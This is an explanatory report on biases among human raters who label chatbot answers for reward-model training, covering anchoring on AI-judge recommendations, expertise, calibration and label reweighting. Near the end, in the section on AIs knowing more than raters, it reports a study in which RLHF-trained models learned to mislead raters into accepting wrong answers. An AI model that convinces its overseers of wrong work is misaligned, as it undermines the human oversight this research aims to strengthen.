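The model was right only 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, so no single rule has strong support. For instance, it is hard to see why raters should need a very negative review but not a very positive one. The set as a whole still worked. The table shows the average error on the next 15 reviews.

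| Reviews | No calibration | Three random reviews first | Three chosen reviews first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Food, second set | 0.44 | Not tested | 0.34 |
| Hotels | 0.21 | Not tested | 0.16 |

The chosen reviews reduced error by 19% in the main experiment, 23% on the second set of food reviews and 24% on hotel reviews, even though the rules came only from food reviews. Random reviews gave about a third of the benefit in the main experiment, so part of the improvement came from warming up. The other two experiments had no random-review group, so warming up might explain more of the improvement there.

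These percentages make the effect look larger than it is. People had to give whole numbers, while a reference score could be 3.4, so even a perfect rater would have had an average error of about 0.2 points. Toker and colleagues report only the error above this minimum. With the minimum included, the 19% reduction becomes about 14%, and the reduction for hotels becomes about 11%. They also added participants until they had enough for statistical significance, which exaggerates the strength of the evidence. This is unlikely to account for p-values of 0.0002 or less, however.

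A developer would gain more from calibration if its raters each label only a few items. Calibrated participants were about as accurate on their first five reviews as uncalibrated ones were after 15. Calibration would therefore help a rater on most of the items if they label 20, but only on about the first 2% if they label 800.

The gain may also disappear when the developer turns scores into preferences. Suppose a rater is one point too generous, giving the plain mortgage answer a 6 instead of a 5 and the page-long one a 4 instead of a 3. Calibration might correct both scores, but the preference label would stay the same. Calibration could change the label only if the rater had misjudged the two answers by different amounts.

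Nor would calibration correct a bias that everyone shares, because the reference scores are themselves averages of people's scores.

### When examples become anchors

Toker's participants saw no suggested scores, whereas a worked example gives raters an answer that they might copy or use as a standard for every later item.

The best evidence that people copy examples comes from writing tasks, not labelling. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets of questions and similar items that crowdworkers wrote to test language models. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions shared one wording pattern, and so did about 61% of what the crowdworkers then wrote. In one dataset, about 36% of the examples asked for the name of something, with wording such as "What is the name", compared with about 59% of the collected questions.

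Some of these patterns might occur because they suit the task, so the researchers asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the datasets, with and without examples in the instructions. Among questions about how long events last, 68% used the words "how long" with examples and 38% without. For the dataset with many questions about names, the shares were 32% and 8%. Ten people is a small sample, but the differences are large.

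Adding more examples did not reliably solve the problem. In five datasets, which tended to have relatively long lists of examples, the pattern was more common in the crowdworkers' writing than in the examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend variety instead, for instance by keeping a growing pool of diverse examples and showing each person a different random sample.

The patterns also affected models trained on the data. Smaller models trained only on questions that fitted the pattern scored about 25% lower on questions that did not fit it than on those that did. Larger models scored 8% lower on average. The two kinds of question may differ in difficulty, but the result suggests that a model can learn the habits of whoever wrote the instructions.

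Raters write little or nothing, so they would have to pick up something other than wording from the examples. If the shorter answer wins in every example, they might conclude that the developer wants short answers. If this led every rater to choose the shorter of two equally good answers 55% of the time, the reward model would learn a reward gap of 0.2 in favour of short answers. With the weak penalty from the earlier calculation (λ = 0.1), a chatbot that initially gave each answer half the time would end up giving the short one 88% of the time.

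A developer might try to balance each example with an opposite one, but the order could still matter. Bahník, Houdek and colleagues (2019), in *Variations on anchoring*, showed people two anchors in opposite directions and found that the second seemed to influence their estimates. If the long answer wins in the last example every rater sees, the raters may still share a bias towards long answers. Randomising the order for each rater would at least make these biases cancel out across the pool.

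### A training item for one pair of answers

No known trial has tested whether worked examples, calibration items or watching another rater reduces anchoring or social projection in preference labels. Toker and colleagues' experiment comes closest for anchoring, but it used sentiment scores and included no worked examples. No study comes as close for social projection. The following training item is therefore an untested illustration of how a developer could apply the research.

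The instructions ask which answer a first-time buyer would find more useful. The prompt is "Should I get a fixed-rate or a variable-rate mortgage?"

Answer A says that a fixed rate keeps payments the same for a set period, while a variable rate can rise or fall. It adds that a fixed rate is safer for someone who could not afford higher payments. Answer B, which is a page long, describes six types of mortgage, explains how central banks affect interest rates and mentions near the end that leaving a fixed-rate deal early often costs a fee, but it never says how to choose. An AI judge recommends B.

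The trainee reads how another rater handled the pair:

1. First impression, before seeing the recommendation: "A is much better. It answers the question and gives the buyer a way to decide."
2. The pull of the recommendation: "The AI prefers B. I've gone back to B and it looks more thorough than I thought, but I notice that I'm only looking for its good points."
3. The check: "What does B tell this buyer that A doesn't? They asked about two types of mortgage, so the other four don't help. The fee does matter, because they might want to move house in a year. And what does A tell them that B doesn't? How to choose."
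4. The revised choice: "A is slightly better. I still disagree with the AI, but it made me notice something missing from A."

In the third step, the rater asks the same question about both answers, because a rater who looked only for reasons against the recommendation might have missed the fee. The rater ends up less sure of A than at first, so the item does not teach trainees to ignore recommendations. The item also shows the rater's hesitation, which a printed solution would normally leave out. To get trainees to think about the example, the developer could hide the last step and ask them to make the choice themselves before reading on.

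Small changes could turn this item into a harmful anchor. If it showed only the pair and the verdict "A is better", trainees could learn only that a short answer beat a long one and that the AI was wrong. If it gave A a score of 5 out of 7, they might compare later answers with that 5. If the first real task were also about fixed rates, they might use A as a reference answer and mark down anything that did not resemble it.

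The item could also pass its author's projection on to raters. The author is guessing that buyers need to know about the fee but not about central banks. A banker writing the item might have considered the section on interest rates essential and trained every rater to agree. The developer should therefore ask first-time buyers which answer they find more useful, and why, before using the pair.

The set should also include items where the AI's recommendation is right and the rater accepts it after checking, and items where the longer answer wins because the buyer needs the detail. If the AI judge is right about 80% of the time in the real work but wrong in every example, trainees will learn to distrust it too much.

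To check whether the worked examples are acting as anchors, a developer could write two versions of them, one in which the shorter answer usually wins and one in which the longer answer usually does, and assign raters to them at random. Both groups would then label the same new pairs. If raters who saw the first version choose shorter answers more often than the other group, the examples have changed raters' preferences about length, whether or not they also taught raters how to check a recommendation.

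## Does expertise protect raters?

Developers often hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to judge answers that other raters can't check. Whether specialists are less likely to follow a displayed score depends on the kind of expertise they have. A banker hired last week has subject knowledge about mortgages. Someone who has compared thousands of chatbot answers has rating experience, but may never have read a mortgage contract. Someone trained in judgement has learned to look for reasons why a displayed score might be wrong, but may know little about mortgages or chatbots. Most research on experts and anchoring concerns subject knowledge.

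### Estate agents and judges

In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents and business students in Tucson, Arizona, to value a house. Everyone toured it and read a packet of information that differed only in the listing price. In the first of two experiments, listing prices ranged from $65,900 to $83,900.

| Group | Average valuation, low listing price | Average valuation, high listing price | Anchoring index |
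|---|---|---|---|
| Estate agents | $67,811 | $75,190 | 41% |
| Students | $63,571 | $72,196 | 48% |

The anchoring index is the difference between the two average valuations divided by the difference between the two listing prices. It would be 0% if people ignored the listing price and 100% if they repeated it. The agents tended to deny that the listing price had affected them, while the students were more willing to admit it.

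Yoon and colleagues cite this work as evidence that agents are "just as anchored" as students. The agents were clearly anchored, but the experiment included only about 20 of them, too few to tell whether they were anchored as much as students or somewhat less. A later field experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an anchoring index of 67% for agents.

A listing price usually carries some information about a house, so the agents had a reason to use it. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested a number that carried no information. They wrote a case about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time and gave it to German judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience. The participants read that the prosecutor demanded either three or nine months on probation, and that this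 number was random. Those who saw the higher number still gave longer sentences.

In another experiment, junior lawyers determined the sentencing demand themselves by rolling dice, which the researchers had loaded to total three or nine. Lawyers who rolled a nine gave sentences of about 8 months on average, and those who rolled a three gave about 5. Yet *Blind or Biased?*, a review of this research (Englich, 2006), reports that 79% of the lawyers said the demand was not relevant to their decision.

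Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe a similar result in *Anchoring effect* with trial judges who averaged more than 15 years' experience. A computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded either 12 or 34 months in prison. The higher demand lengthened the judges' sentences by almost 8 months, which gives an anchoring index of about 36%.

These experiments show that an irrelevant number can influence legal professionals, but they did not include lay people, so they can't show whether lay people would have been influenced more. Englich reports that experienced judges felt much more certain of their sentences than junior lawyers did, though their sentences were just as biased. If raters are similar, a developer who gives more weight to confident raters may be favoring experience without reducing anchoring.

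Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), combined 29 studies with 2,177 legal professionals, including law students, and 6,372 lay people. The average effect was large between high and low anchors (d = 0.91) and smaller between an anchor and no anchor (d = 0.58). They had predicted that professionals would anchor less, partly because professionals know earlier cases that could serve as better reference points, but they found only preliminary evidence that legal expertise makes a difference. Few of the studies tested both groups on the same case, so any difference between the groups could partly come from differences in the cases and anchors.

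Results also vary widely among professionals. In the meta-analysis's studies of experienced international arbitrators, the effect of a high anchor compared with a low one ranged from d = 0.03 to d = 1.75. *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, an earlier meta-analysis by Orr and Guthrie, found a smaller average effect among professional negotiators, but the difference was not statistically significant.

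### When knowledge reduces anchoring

Other studies have found a clearer benefit from knowledge. In *Knowledge matters* (2013), people who knew more about a subject anchored less, whether researchers tested their knowledge or asked them to rate it. Participants from the United States and India also tended to anchor less on questions about their own country than on questions about the other. General carefulness is therefore a less likely explanation, because each group had the advantage only on familiar questions.

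*Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* reports two preregistered experiments, with 567 participants in total, in which people trained to become experts at a task anchored less than novices did. Earlier studies had variously found that experts anchored less than novices, about as much, or more.

Under the formula for the best weight on advice, more accurate raters should adjust their scores less, which may partly explain these mixed results. If a colleague's score is 2 points higher than the rater's own, a rater who is as accurate as the colleague should move up by 1 point, but a specialist whose errors are typically half as large as the colleague's should move up by only 0.4.

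Knowledge can reduce anchoring in this way only if it makes the specialist's own estimate more precise. A judge cannot work out from legal knowledge exactly how many months a shoplifter should serve. According to Englich, experienced judges who read the same shoplifting case reached decisions ranging from acquittal to 15 months in prison.

Specialist raters will often be in the same position as those judges. Suppose an AI judge recommends a mortgage answer that says a variable rate can never rise. A banker knows this is wrong and can reject the answer with confidence. But if the answer is correct and a colleague has given it a 6 out of 7 for helpfulness, the banker may not be able to tell from knowledge of mortgages whether it deserves a 4 or a 5. Subject knowledge should therefore protect labels about factual errors better than scores for general quality.

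Expertise may even give specialists a reason to take an anchor seriously. *Moody experts* (Englich and Soder, 2009) compared junior lawyers with students of subjects other than law on the shoplifting case. Participants first wrote about a happy or sad event from their lives, then saw a prosecutor's demand of three or nine months. The higher demand raised the lawyers' average sentence by 3.2 months if they had written about a happy event and 2.6 months if they had written about a sad one. For the students, the increases were 0.3 months with a happy event and 3.1 months with a sad one.

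Averaged over both moods, the demand shifted the lawyers' sentences more than the students', but the difference was not statistically significant. Lawyers know that a prosecutor's demand matters in a real court, and nobody had told them that this one was random. A doctor might also have good reason to trust another doctor's score. The lawyers were also more certain of their sentences, at 6.4 on a nine-point scale compared with 4.8 for the students.

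The precision of the anchor can matter too. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* summarises research on price negotiations in which more precise numbers, such as €978,781.63 for a house, had a stronger effect on amateurs but could backfire with experts. Similarly, a score of 6.37 from an AI judge might sway a lay rater but make a specialist suspicious, though this is a guess from research on prices.

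There is less evidence about experience in rating. In Mathur and colleagues' translation data, the previous score influenced reliable workers less as they progressed through a batch. Practice may therefore help, but this is weak evidence about raters who have worked for years. It is also unclear how much specialists gain from training in judgement. Yoon and colleagues recruited students, staff and local residents through a university, not professionals working on problems in their own field. But Heerma van Voss and colleagues trained government risk analysts, who showed less confirmation bias afterwards, so professional experience doesn't seem to prevent people from learning.

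### The curse of knowledge

Expertise can make it harder to predict what lay users want. In a 1989 study of a related problem, the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber gave one group of students information about several companies and asked them to estimate each company's earnings for a later year. A second group learned the actual earnings and had to predict the first group's estimates. The second group could make more money by ignoring the actual earnings, but their predictions were too close to them. Trading with one another in a market reduced this error by about half.

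Camerer and colleagues called the error the curse of knowledge. It resembles social projection, except that people rely too much on their own knowledge rather than their own preferences. The two errors can affect the same rater separately. For example, a banker who dislikes jargon might still assume that most buyers understand it.

Suppose one mortgage answer explains the term "loan-to-value ratio" and a shorter one uses it without explanation. The 30% of first-time buyers who know the term prefer the shorter answer, and the other 70% prefer the explanation. If a banker rating the answers thinks that 60% of buyers know the term, they will predict that most buyers prefer the shorter answer, and the label will be wrong. Training the banker to discount their own taste would not help, because the mistake is about what buyers know.

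Pamela Hinds found a similar problem in 1999 when she asked people with different levels of expertise to predict how long novices would need for a complex task. The more expert people predicted worse because they underestimated the difficulty, and they were resistant to techniques meant to correct this. Her results suggested that people with intermediate expertise might predict novices' times best, perhaps because they still remember what was hard. By the same reasoning, someone who bought their first home last year might judge mortgage answers for buyers better than a banker or someone who has never considered buying.

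Marketing managers predict other people's preferences as part of their job, but they also project their own preferences onto consumers. In *Managerial Empathy Facilitates Egocentric Predictions of Consumer Preferences* (2015), Johannes Hattula and colleagues report four studies with 480 experienced managers. Managers who took the consumer's perspective relied more on their own preferences and were less likely to use market research. The researchers suggest that imagining a consumer made the managers think of themselves as consumers. Explicitly telling managers to suppress their own preferences reduced this effect.

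This partly conflicts with Eyal and colleagues' experiments, in which taking another person's perspective made people rely less on their own views. The difference may depend on whether people can easily imagine themselves in the other role. The managers also became less likely to use market research, so a specialist rater who receives data about buyers may have to be persuaded to use it.

Specialist knowledge is much less of a problem when the users are also specialists. A pharmacist judging answers written for pharmacists can reasonably assume that readers know standard terms. A developer could also have bankers check whether mortgage answers are correct and first-time buyers choose between the correct ones.

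### Worked examples for specialists

The training that works best for novices may work poorly for specialists. *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (2003), by Slava Kalyuga, Paul Ayres and colleagues, reviews the evidence. Worked examples help novices because they don't have to search for a method. People who already know the method often learn more by solving problems themselves. Worked examples make them read steps they don't need and reconcile those steps with what they know, which takes attention away from learning.

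In a series of experiments by Kalyuga and others, apprentices in skilled trades learned to write programs for switching circuits. Worked examples were better at first, but the advantage disappeared and then reversed as they gained experience. A 2025 meta-analysis by Leonard Tetzlaff and colleagues found this pattern more generally. People with little prior knowledge learned about half a standard deviation more when they had a lot of guidance, while people with more knowledge learned about 0.4 standard deviations more when they had less.

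None of this research tested raters, but it suggests that developers should not train specialists and newcomers with the same material. A doctor would gain little from a worked comparison that explains at length why a drug dose is wrong. But the same doctor may be a novice at noticing when an AI judge's recommendation is influencing them, or at predicting what patients find clear. A worked example for doctors could therefore leave out the medical explanation and show only how another doctor checked the recommendation and compared their guess about what patients would choose with what patients actually chose.

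The developer could then show fewer steps of the decision as the rater improves. The first item might show the whole decision, the next might leave the final choice to the rater, and later ones might leave every step to the rater and give feedback afterward. The developer could use a few test items to decide where each rater should begin. Job titles are a poor guide, because a doctor with twenty years of practice may never have compared two chatbot answers.

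### Expert and lay labels for AI outputs

Some studies have directly compared expert and lay judgements of AI outputs. One used Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. In 2024, its researchers had graduate students act as experts and check two sets of comparisons sampled from the site, using a search engine to verify facts. Users agreed with the experts 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the expert and the chatbots compared. The experts agreed with each other about 79% of the time in one set and 90% in the other.

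Experts also disagree with one another, so the gap between experts and users is smaller than it first looks. Suppose two experts agree on 80% of pairs and a lay rater agrees with each of them on 75%. If every pair has a better answer and all errors are independent, each expert is wrong about 11% of the time and the lay rater about 18%. If the experts share a bias, this calculation overstates their accuracy.

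Long experience does not guarantee high agreement. In *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI study of professional tasks, specialists with an average of 14 years' experience compared work by AI models with work by other professionals, without knowing which was which. Two specialists agreed about 71% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to the Chatbot Arena figures, because the tasks were different and some pairs may have been much closer in quality.

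AI judges are not an easy replacement for specialists either. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (2025), Annalisa Szymanski and colleagues asked dietitians and mental health professionals to compare AI answers to questions in their fields. An AI judge agreed with the dietitians' overall preferences 68% of the time and with the mental health professionals' 64% of the time. Choosing between two answers at random would produce agreement about half the time.

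Subject knowledge makes a larger difference where answers can be checked. For *GPQA* (2023), David Rein and colleagues had specialists write difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered only 34% correctly, despite spending more than half an hour per question on average and being able to search the web. Guessing would give 25%. The participants were answering questions, not comparing AI outputs, but a rater who can't find the right answer in half an hour will also struggle to tell which of two chatbot answers is right.

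Using experts can change which systems look best. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Markus Freitag and colleagues had professional translators assess machine translations by marking individual errors with the whole document in view. Their ranking of the systems differed substantially from one based on crowdworkers' scores, and the translators clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. The crowdworkers had also used a simpler scoring method, so expertise may not explain all of the difference.

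There is less evidence about how expert labels affect a reward model. Zhilin Wang and colleagues recruited specialists to label questions on science and programming for Nvidia's preference dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). Reward models trained on the dataset scored about 10 percentage points higher than earlier ones on two benchmarks. The dataset also covered new kinds of prompt, so the specialists may account for only part of the improvement. A cleaner test would have specialists and lay raters label the same pairs, train one reward model on each set of labels, and compare the two models. For the mortgage answers, the test should measure both factual accuracy and how well the scores predict what first-time buyers want, since specialists could improve the first and worsen the second.

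### When the AI knows more than the rater

Hiring better specialists stops helping once an AI knows more than any of them. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its o1 model had outscored specialists on a subset of the *GPQA* questions. AISI assumes in its research agenda that the model knows more about the task than the human raters and any AI assistants helping them.

Raters who can't check an answer have little basis for correcting an anchor's influence. Suppose the mortgage question is about an obscure tax rule. Answer A says a fee is deductible, answer B says it isn't, and an AI judge recommends B. A rater who has learned to consider the opposite may notice the recommendation's influence and try to think of a reason B could be wrong. But they don't know the rule, so any reason they think of may be irrelevant.

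Resisting the recommendation could even make the label worse. If the AI judge is right on 90% of such pairs and the rater alone would be right on 60%, a rater who always follows the judge will be right on 90%, while one who relies on their own judgement for a random 30% of pairs will be right on only 81%. But the labels of a rater who always follows the judge add nothing to its recommendations, so the developer has paid for a human check without getting one.

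Training would help only if it led raters to resist mainly wrong recommendations. If they overrode 30% of the wrong recommendations and only 2% of the right ones, they would be right about 91% of the time. The gain would be small because wrong recommendations are rare, but it would come from correcting the errors that human oversight is supposed to catch.

Raters without subject knowledge might still notice that an answer contradicts itself, cites a source that doesn't support it, or fails to address the question. People can also sometimes judge whether a human expert is trustworthy from tone, confidence and crispness, and in its agenda AISI proposes looking for similar superficial signals in AI models. AISI also proposes testing whether questioning the model helps raters judge its answers, and which questions work best.

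Superficial signs of quality may become less reliable when developers train a model on raters' judgements. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), giving raters 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. RLHF made the models better at convincing raters but not at doing the tasks. The rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems. A rater who has learned to trust calm, well-organised answers could be rewarding the model for its style.

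Training in judgement could instead teach raters to recognise when they can't tell which answer is right, and to say so. The developer could then send the pair to a specialist or leave it out of the training data. Admitting uncertainty would be difficult for raters who can see an AI's advice, since people who could see such advice almost stopped saying "I don't know". The hardest pairs would also go unlabelled when no specialist can check them. No known trial has tested whether training in judgement can make up for missing knowledge, either by helping raters find errors they can't check directly or by helping them admit that they can't judge.

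## Changing the task or the data instead of the rater

Besides training raters, a developer can reduce bias in preference labels by changing what raters see on the screen or by correcting the data after collecting it. Neither approach depends on raters remembering their training weeks later, but each works on some biases and misses others.

### Hiding and balancing anchors

The easiest change is to randomise the positions of the two answers and the order in which each rater sees the items. This turns order effects into noise, but it doesn't reduce the influence of an AI judge's recommendation or a rater's own taste, because neither depends on the order.

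A developer can hide the AI judge's recommendation and colleagues' scores until the rater has chosen. The software records the first choice, then shows the recommendation and lets the rater reconsider. The developer then has separate records of the rater's judgment and the AI judge's recommendation, and can decide later how much weight to give each. If raters see the recommendation first, every label mixes the two. The main drawback is the time raters spend reconsidering. Developers often show suggestions first to save time, but GPT-4's suggestions saved none in Schroeder and colleagues' tagging experiment.

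When a task needs a starting point, the developer can instead add a second one that biases answers in the opposite direction. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, compared both remedies in a procedure that decision analysts use to measure people's preferences. Their 320 participants imagined renting a flat for between €700 and €1,500 a month. Each participant named a rent in that range for which a drop from €1,500 to that rent would be worth as much to them as a further drop from there to €700.

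Before naming a rent, one group answered questions about two low rents (€860 and €1,020) and another about two high ones (€1,340 and €1,180). Two more groups answered questions about one low and one high rent, in opposite orders, and a fifth group had no such questions. Everyone did the same for the length of their commute. The table shows how far up the range each group's average answer was.

| Starting points shown | Rent | Commute |
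|---|---|---|
| Low | 42% | 40% |
| None | 43% | 41% |
| Low, then high | 45% | 39% |
| High, then low | 46% | 40% |
| High | 49% | 45% |

The low and high groups differed by d = 0.59 for rent and 0.42 for the commute. Sun and colleagues conclude that removing anchors and balancing them worked about equally well, since the three middle groups did not differ significantly. But people who saw no anchors gave almost the same rent as people who saw low ones. If the answers given without anchors are the best standard, only the high anchors had much effect, and balancing left between a third and a half of that effect in place. The evidence on commuting is weaker because the overall difference among the five groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

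Hiding an anchor from raters looks safer than balancing it with an opposite one. If a colleague's score of 6 out of 7 is fair, showing an invented 2 beside it makes raters less accurate. Sun and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that people may over-correct if the opposite anchor is too implausible.

### Asking a different question

Hiding a score doesn't stop raters' own opinions from affecting their labels. In *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019) found that crowdworkers were more likely to label a statement as neutral if they agreed with it. Two possible remedies are to ask workers how other people would label the statement, and to remind them of their own leanings.

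Asking raters how others would answer works only partly, because raters project their own preferences, but it can still be worth doing. In the earlier example, the banker prefers the page-long mortgage answer B by a reward gap of 2, and first-time buyers prefer the plain answer A by 1. Asked for a personal preference, the banker would choose A only 12% of the time. Asked what buyers prefer, a banker who gives their own taste half the weight would choose A 38% of the time. Training that cut this weight from half to a quarter would raise that to 56%.

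Measured by the reward gap, the new question removes half the error and the training removes half of the rest. A developer who wants to know what buyers prefer should therefore fix the question before paying for training. The calculation assumes that the banker has a fair idea of what buyers want.

A reminder might read, "You told us that you like answers with formulas. First-time buyers may not." Warnings have generally done little to reduce anchoring, but this one shows each rater which way they are likely to err, and a similar instruction helped the marketing managers. Some raters might over-correct. The developer would need to survey raters briefly about their tastes, and could also use the results to check whether those tastes predict the raters' labels.

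### A checklist for finding biases

Before changing a task, a developer has to identify which biases it could cause. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) provides 12 questions, each covering one bias, adapted from a list that Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors wrote for business decisions. For example, the developer asks whether workers might rely too much on a reference point (anchoring), whether they can see other people's evaluations (the bandwagon effect), and whether they have a financial reason to favour some items (self-interest).

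None of the 12 questions covers social projection. A developer of reward models could add one, such as "Do my instructions ask raters to predict what other people want, and if so, how would the raters know?"

Draws and colleagues applied the checklist to their own task, in which crowdworkers scored how strongly search results supported or opposed a position, such as "zoos should exist." The checklist led them to suspect several biases, including anchoring on the first item and influence from workers' own opinions. In a pilot with 109 workers, the first score a worker gave correlated at 0.31 with the average of their later scores, and workers' opinions correlated at 0.27 with their average scores. The researchers then dropped ambiguous search results and recruited only workers with better records. Among the 56 workers in the new version, the correlations were 0.04 and −0.07. Agreement between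 workers also rose, from 0.21 to 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The researchers changed the items, the workers and the range of topics together, so it is hard to say which change helped. The first correlation is also an uncertain measure of anchoring, since a rater who gives generous scores throughout would produce it without anchoring.

Dropping ambiguous items would do more harm in preference labelling than it did here. Anchors change the most choices on close pairs, so leaving these pairs out reduces bias, but it also gives the reward model no direct information about answers of similar quality.

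The checklist itself takes little time, and few researchers seem to have done anything similar. Draws and colleagues reviewed 27 crowdsourcing papers from 2018 to 2020 and could not rule out anchoring in 81% of them. Only eight of the papers considered cognitive biases at all.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

A developer who already has the labels can try to correct them. The standard choice model usually gives every label the same rationality parameter β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes a way to give each label its own:

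1. A language model, here called the bias judge, receives the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice. It estimates D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice.
2. The developer converts D into a value of β between 0 and 1, using the formula β = σ(k(θ − D)).
3. The developer trains the reward model as usual, but with each label's own β in the loss.

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k sets how steeply β falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, β is 0.98 for a choice with D = 0.1 and 0.02 for a choice with D = 0.9. If the reward model starts by scoring two answers equally, the correction from each label is proportional to β, so the suspect label (D = 0.9) moves the scores only about 2% as far as the trusted one.

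D depends on both the question and the answer the rater chose. If a question leads most people into a mistake and one rater avoids it, that rater's label keeps a high β. Lowering β for every label on such a question would also discount the labels of raters who got it right.

Lowering β equally for all labels would only rescale the fitted gaps and leave the order of the answers unchanged. The order reverses only if β is higher for the labels that favour A than for those that favour B, by a ratio large enough to outweigh B's greater number of labels. If three quarters of the labels favour B, β must be more than three times as high for the labels that favour A.

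The researchers tested the method on two sets of questions designed to bring out cognitive biases. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases, including anchoring, and CogBias has about 29,000 questions on 29 biases. For each question, the researchers paired the correct (or least biased) answer with a biased one. They simulated human raters by marking the biased answer as preferred in three labels out of four. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model.

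The table shows how often the language model answered new CogBias questions correctly after training. Before any of this training, it answered 42.4% correctly.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Same β for every label | β adjusted for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When β was the same for every label and only a quarter of the labels were correct, the trained model gave almost no correct answers, because optimisation amplified the majority's error. Other fixed values of β did no better, as expected from the algebra, and neither did random ones. On BRU, the adjusted method reached 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for a fixed β. It also beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, but with only 21 test questions this difference was not statistically significant.

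The results depended heavily on how well the bias judge recognised each kind of bias. Adjusting β raised accuracy by over 80 points for the 21 kinds that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four kinds where it was close to guessing.

This dependence makes it unclear what the human labels contributed. The bias judge already identified the more biased answer in 82% of CogBias pairs, so a developer who trusted it that much could have let it choose the answers. The method makes more sense when raters know something the bias judge does not, but the experiment had no raters who could have had such knowledge.

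Preference labels would also be harder to judge than these questions, because each biased answer in the experiment was a recognisable mistake. If a rater chose the page-long mortgage answer because a colleague's high score appeared beside it, the bias judge couldn't tell that from the answer. The developer would also have to record what was on the screen and give the judge that record. To detect projection, the judge would need accurate information about what first-time buyers want, and language models have also shown a false consensus effect.

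Lowering β can also overcorrect. Suppose again that buyers prefer A by 0.5 and that a shared bias reduces A's share of the labels from 62% to 43%. If the bias judge gives every choice of B a β of 0.02 and every choice of A a β of 0.98, the reward model puts A ahead by more than 4. The order is right, but the gap is over eight times too large. The method has also discounted the 38% of labels that would have favoured B even without the bias.

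The researchers tuned k and θ on questions with known answers, and they used 20 labelled examples of each bias in CogBias to correct the bias judge where it was consistently wrong. A developer without an answer key would need some trusted labels, perhaps from buyers, to do the same. The researchers acknowledge that using a language model to overrule people's stated choices risks paternalism, but say they do so only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

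### Removing inconsistent raters

A simpler correction is to remove raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Position* claims that many labels represent no genuine preference, looked for such raters in two datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers, one person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of various requests from 0 to 100. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

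Rater inconsistency skewed the combined labels in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

This kind of filtering changes nearly one safety label in five, so a developer can't treat it as routine cleaning. It is less clear whether the changes make the labels better. Consistent raters might be more careful, but people who rate almost everything near the top of the scale also have little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

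Consistent raters can still be biased. A banker who always prefers the answer with the formula would pass every consistency test, and so would a rater who always follows the AI judge. Sun and colleagues studied a procedure that includes a consistency check, and they point out that the check can't detect an anchor that has shifted all of a person's answers in the same direction. Filtering is more useful against influences that vary from one rating to the next, such as wording or the previous item.

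Inconsistency is also hard to screen for in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of it. A developer has to repeat some items to find it, and repeating one in ten adds about 10% to the cost of labelling.

### If there was no preference to recover

Ghafouri and colleagues also question whether preference labels always reflect real preferences. They examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had scored the same answer twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, in which the person had no real preference and answered because the task required it. In another 14, they thought the person had constructed a preference on the spot from whatever considerations came to mind. They attributed four to misreading or confusion about the task, and only one to a genuine but unsettled preference.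 These classifications are the researchers' interpretations and cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common each type is among labels in general.

Adjusting β relies on the opposite assumption, that people have true preferences which a bias can hide. If they don't, debiasing may create a preference instead of recovering one. Suppose a rater has no view on two mortgage answers. With a recommendation for B on the screen, they choose B. After writing down a reason against the recommendation, they choose A. Writing down the reason may have produced the choice of A, just as the recommendation produced the choice of B, so the developer could be wrong to call A the rater's real preference. The same objection applies to training.

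A developer can get some evidence of whether labels reflect a preference by trying several remedies. If about the same share of raters choose A whether the recommendation is hidden, balanced or argued against, the result doesn't depend much on the method, and it is more reasonable to call it a preference. If the share differs with each remedy, the labels partly reflect which remedy was used. Sun and colleagues' three remedies gave similar rents, which is mildly reassuring, though moderate differences could have gone undetected in groups of about 60 people.

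Unstable preferences can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can defensibly train on this as a weak preference for A. This is a reason to randomize the order and wording and average the results, instead of looking for one neutral presentation. The reasoning doesn't apply when the rater has no preference, because the average then reflects only the contexts the developer happened to use. In those cases, the developer should let raters record a tie or leave the pair out.

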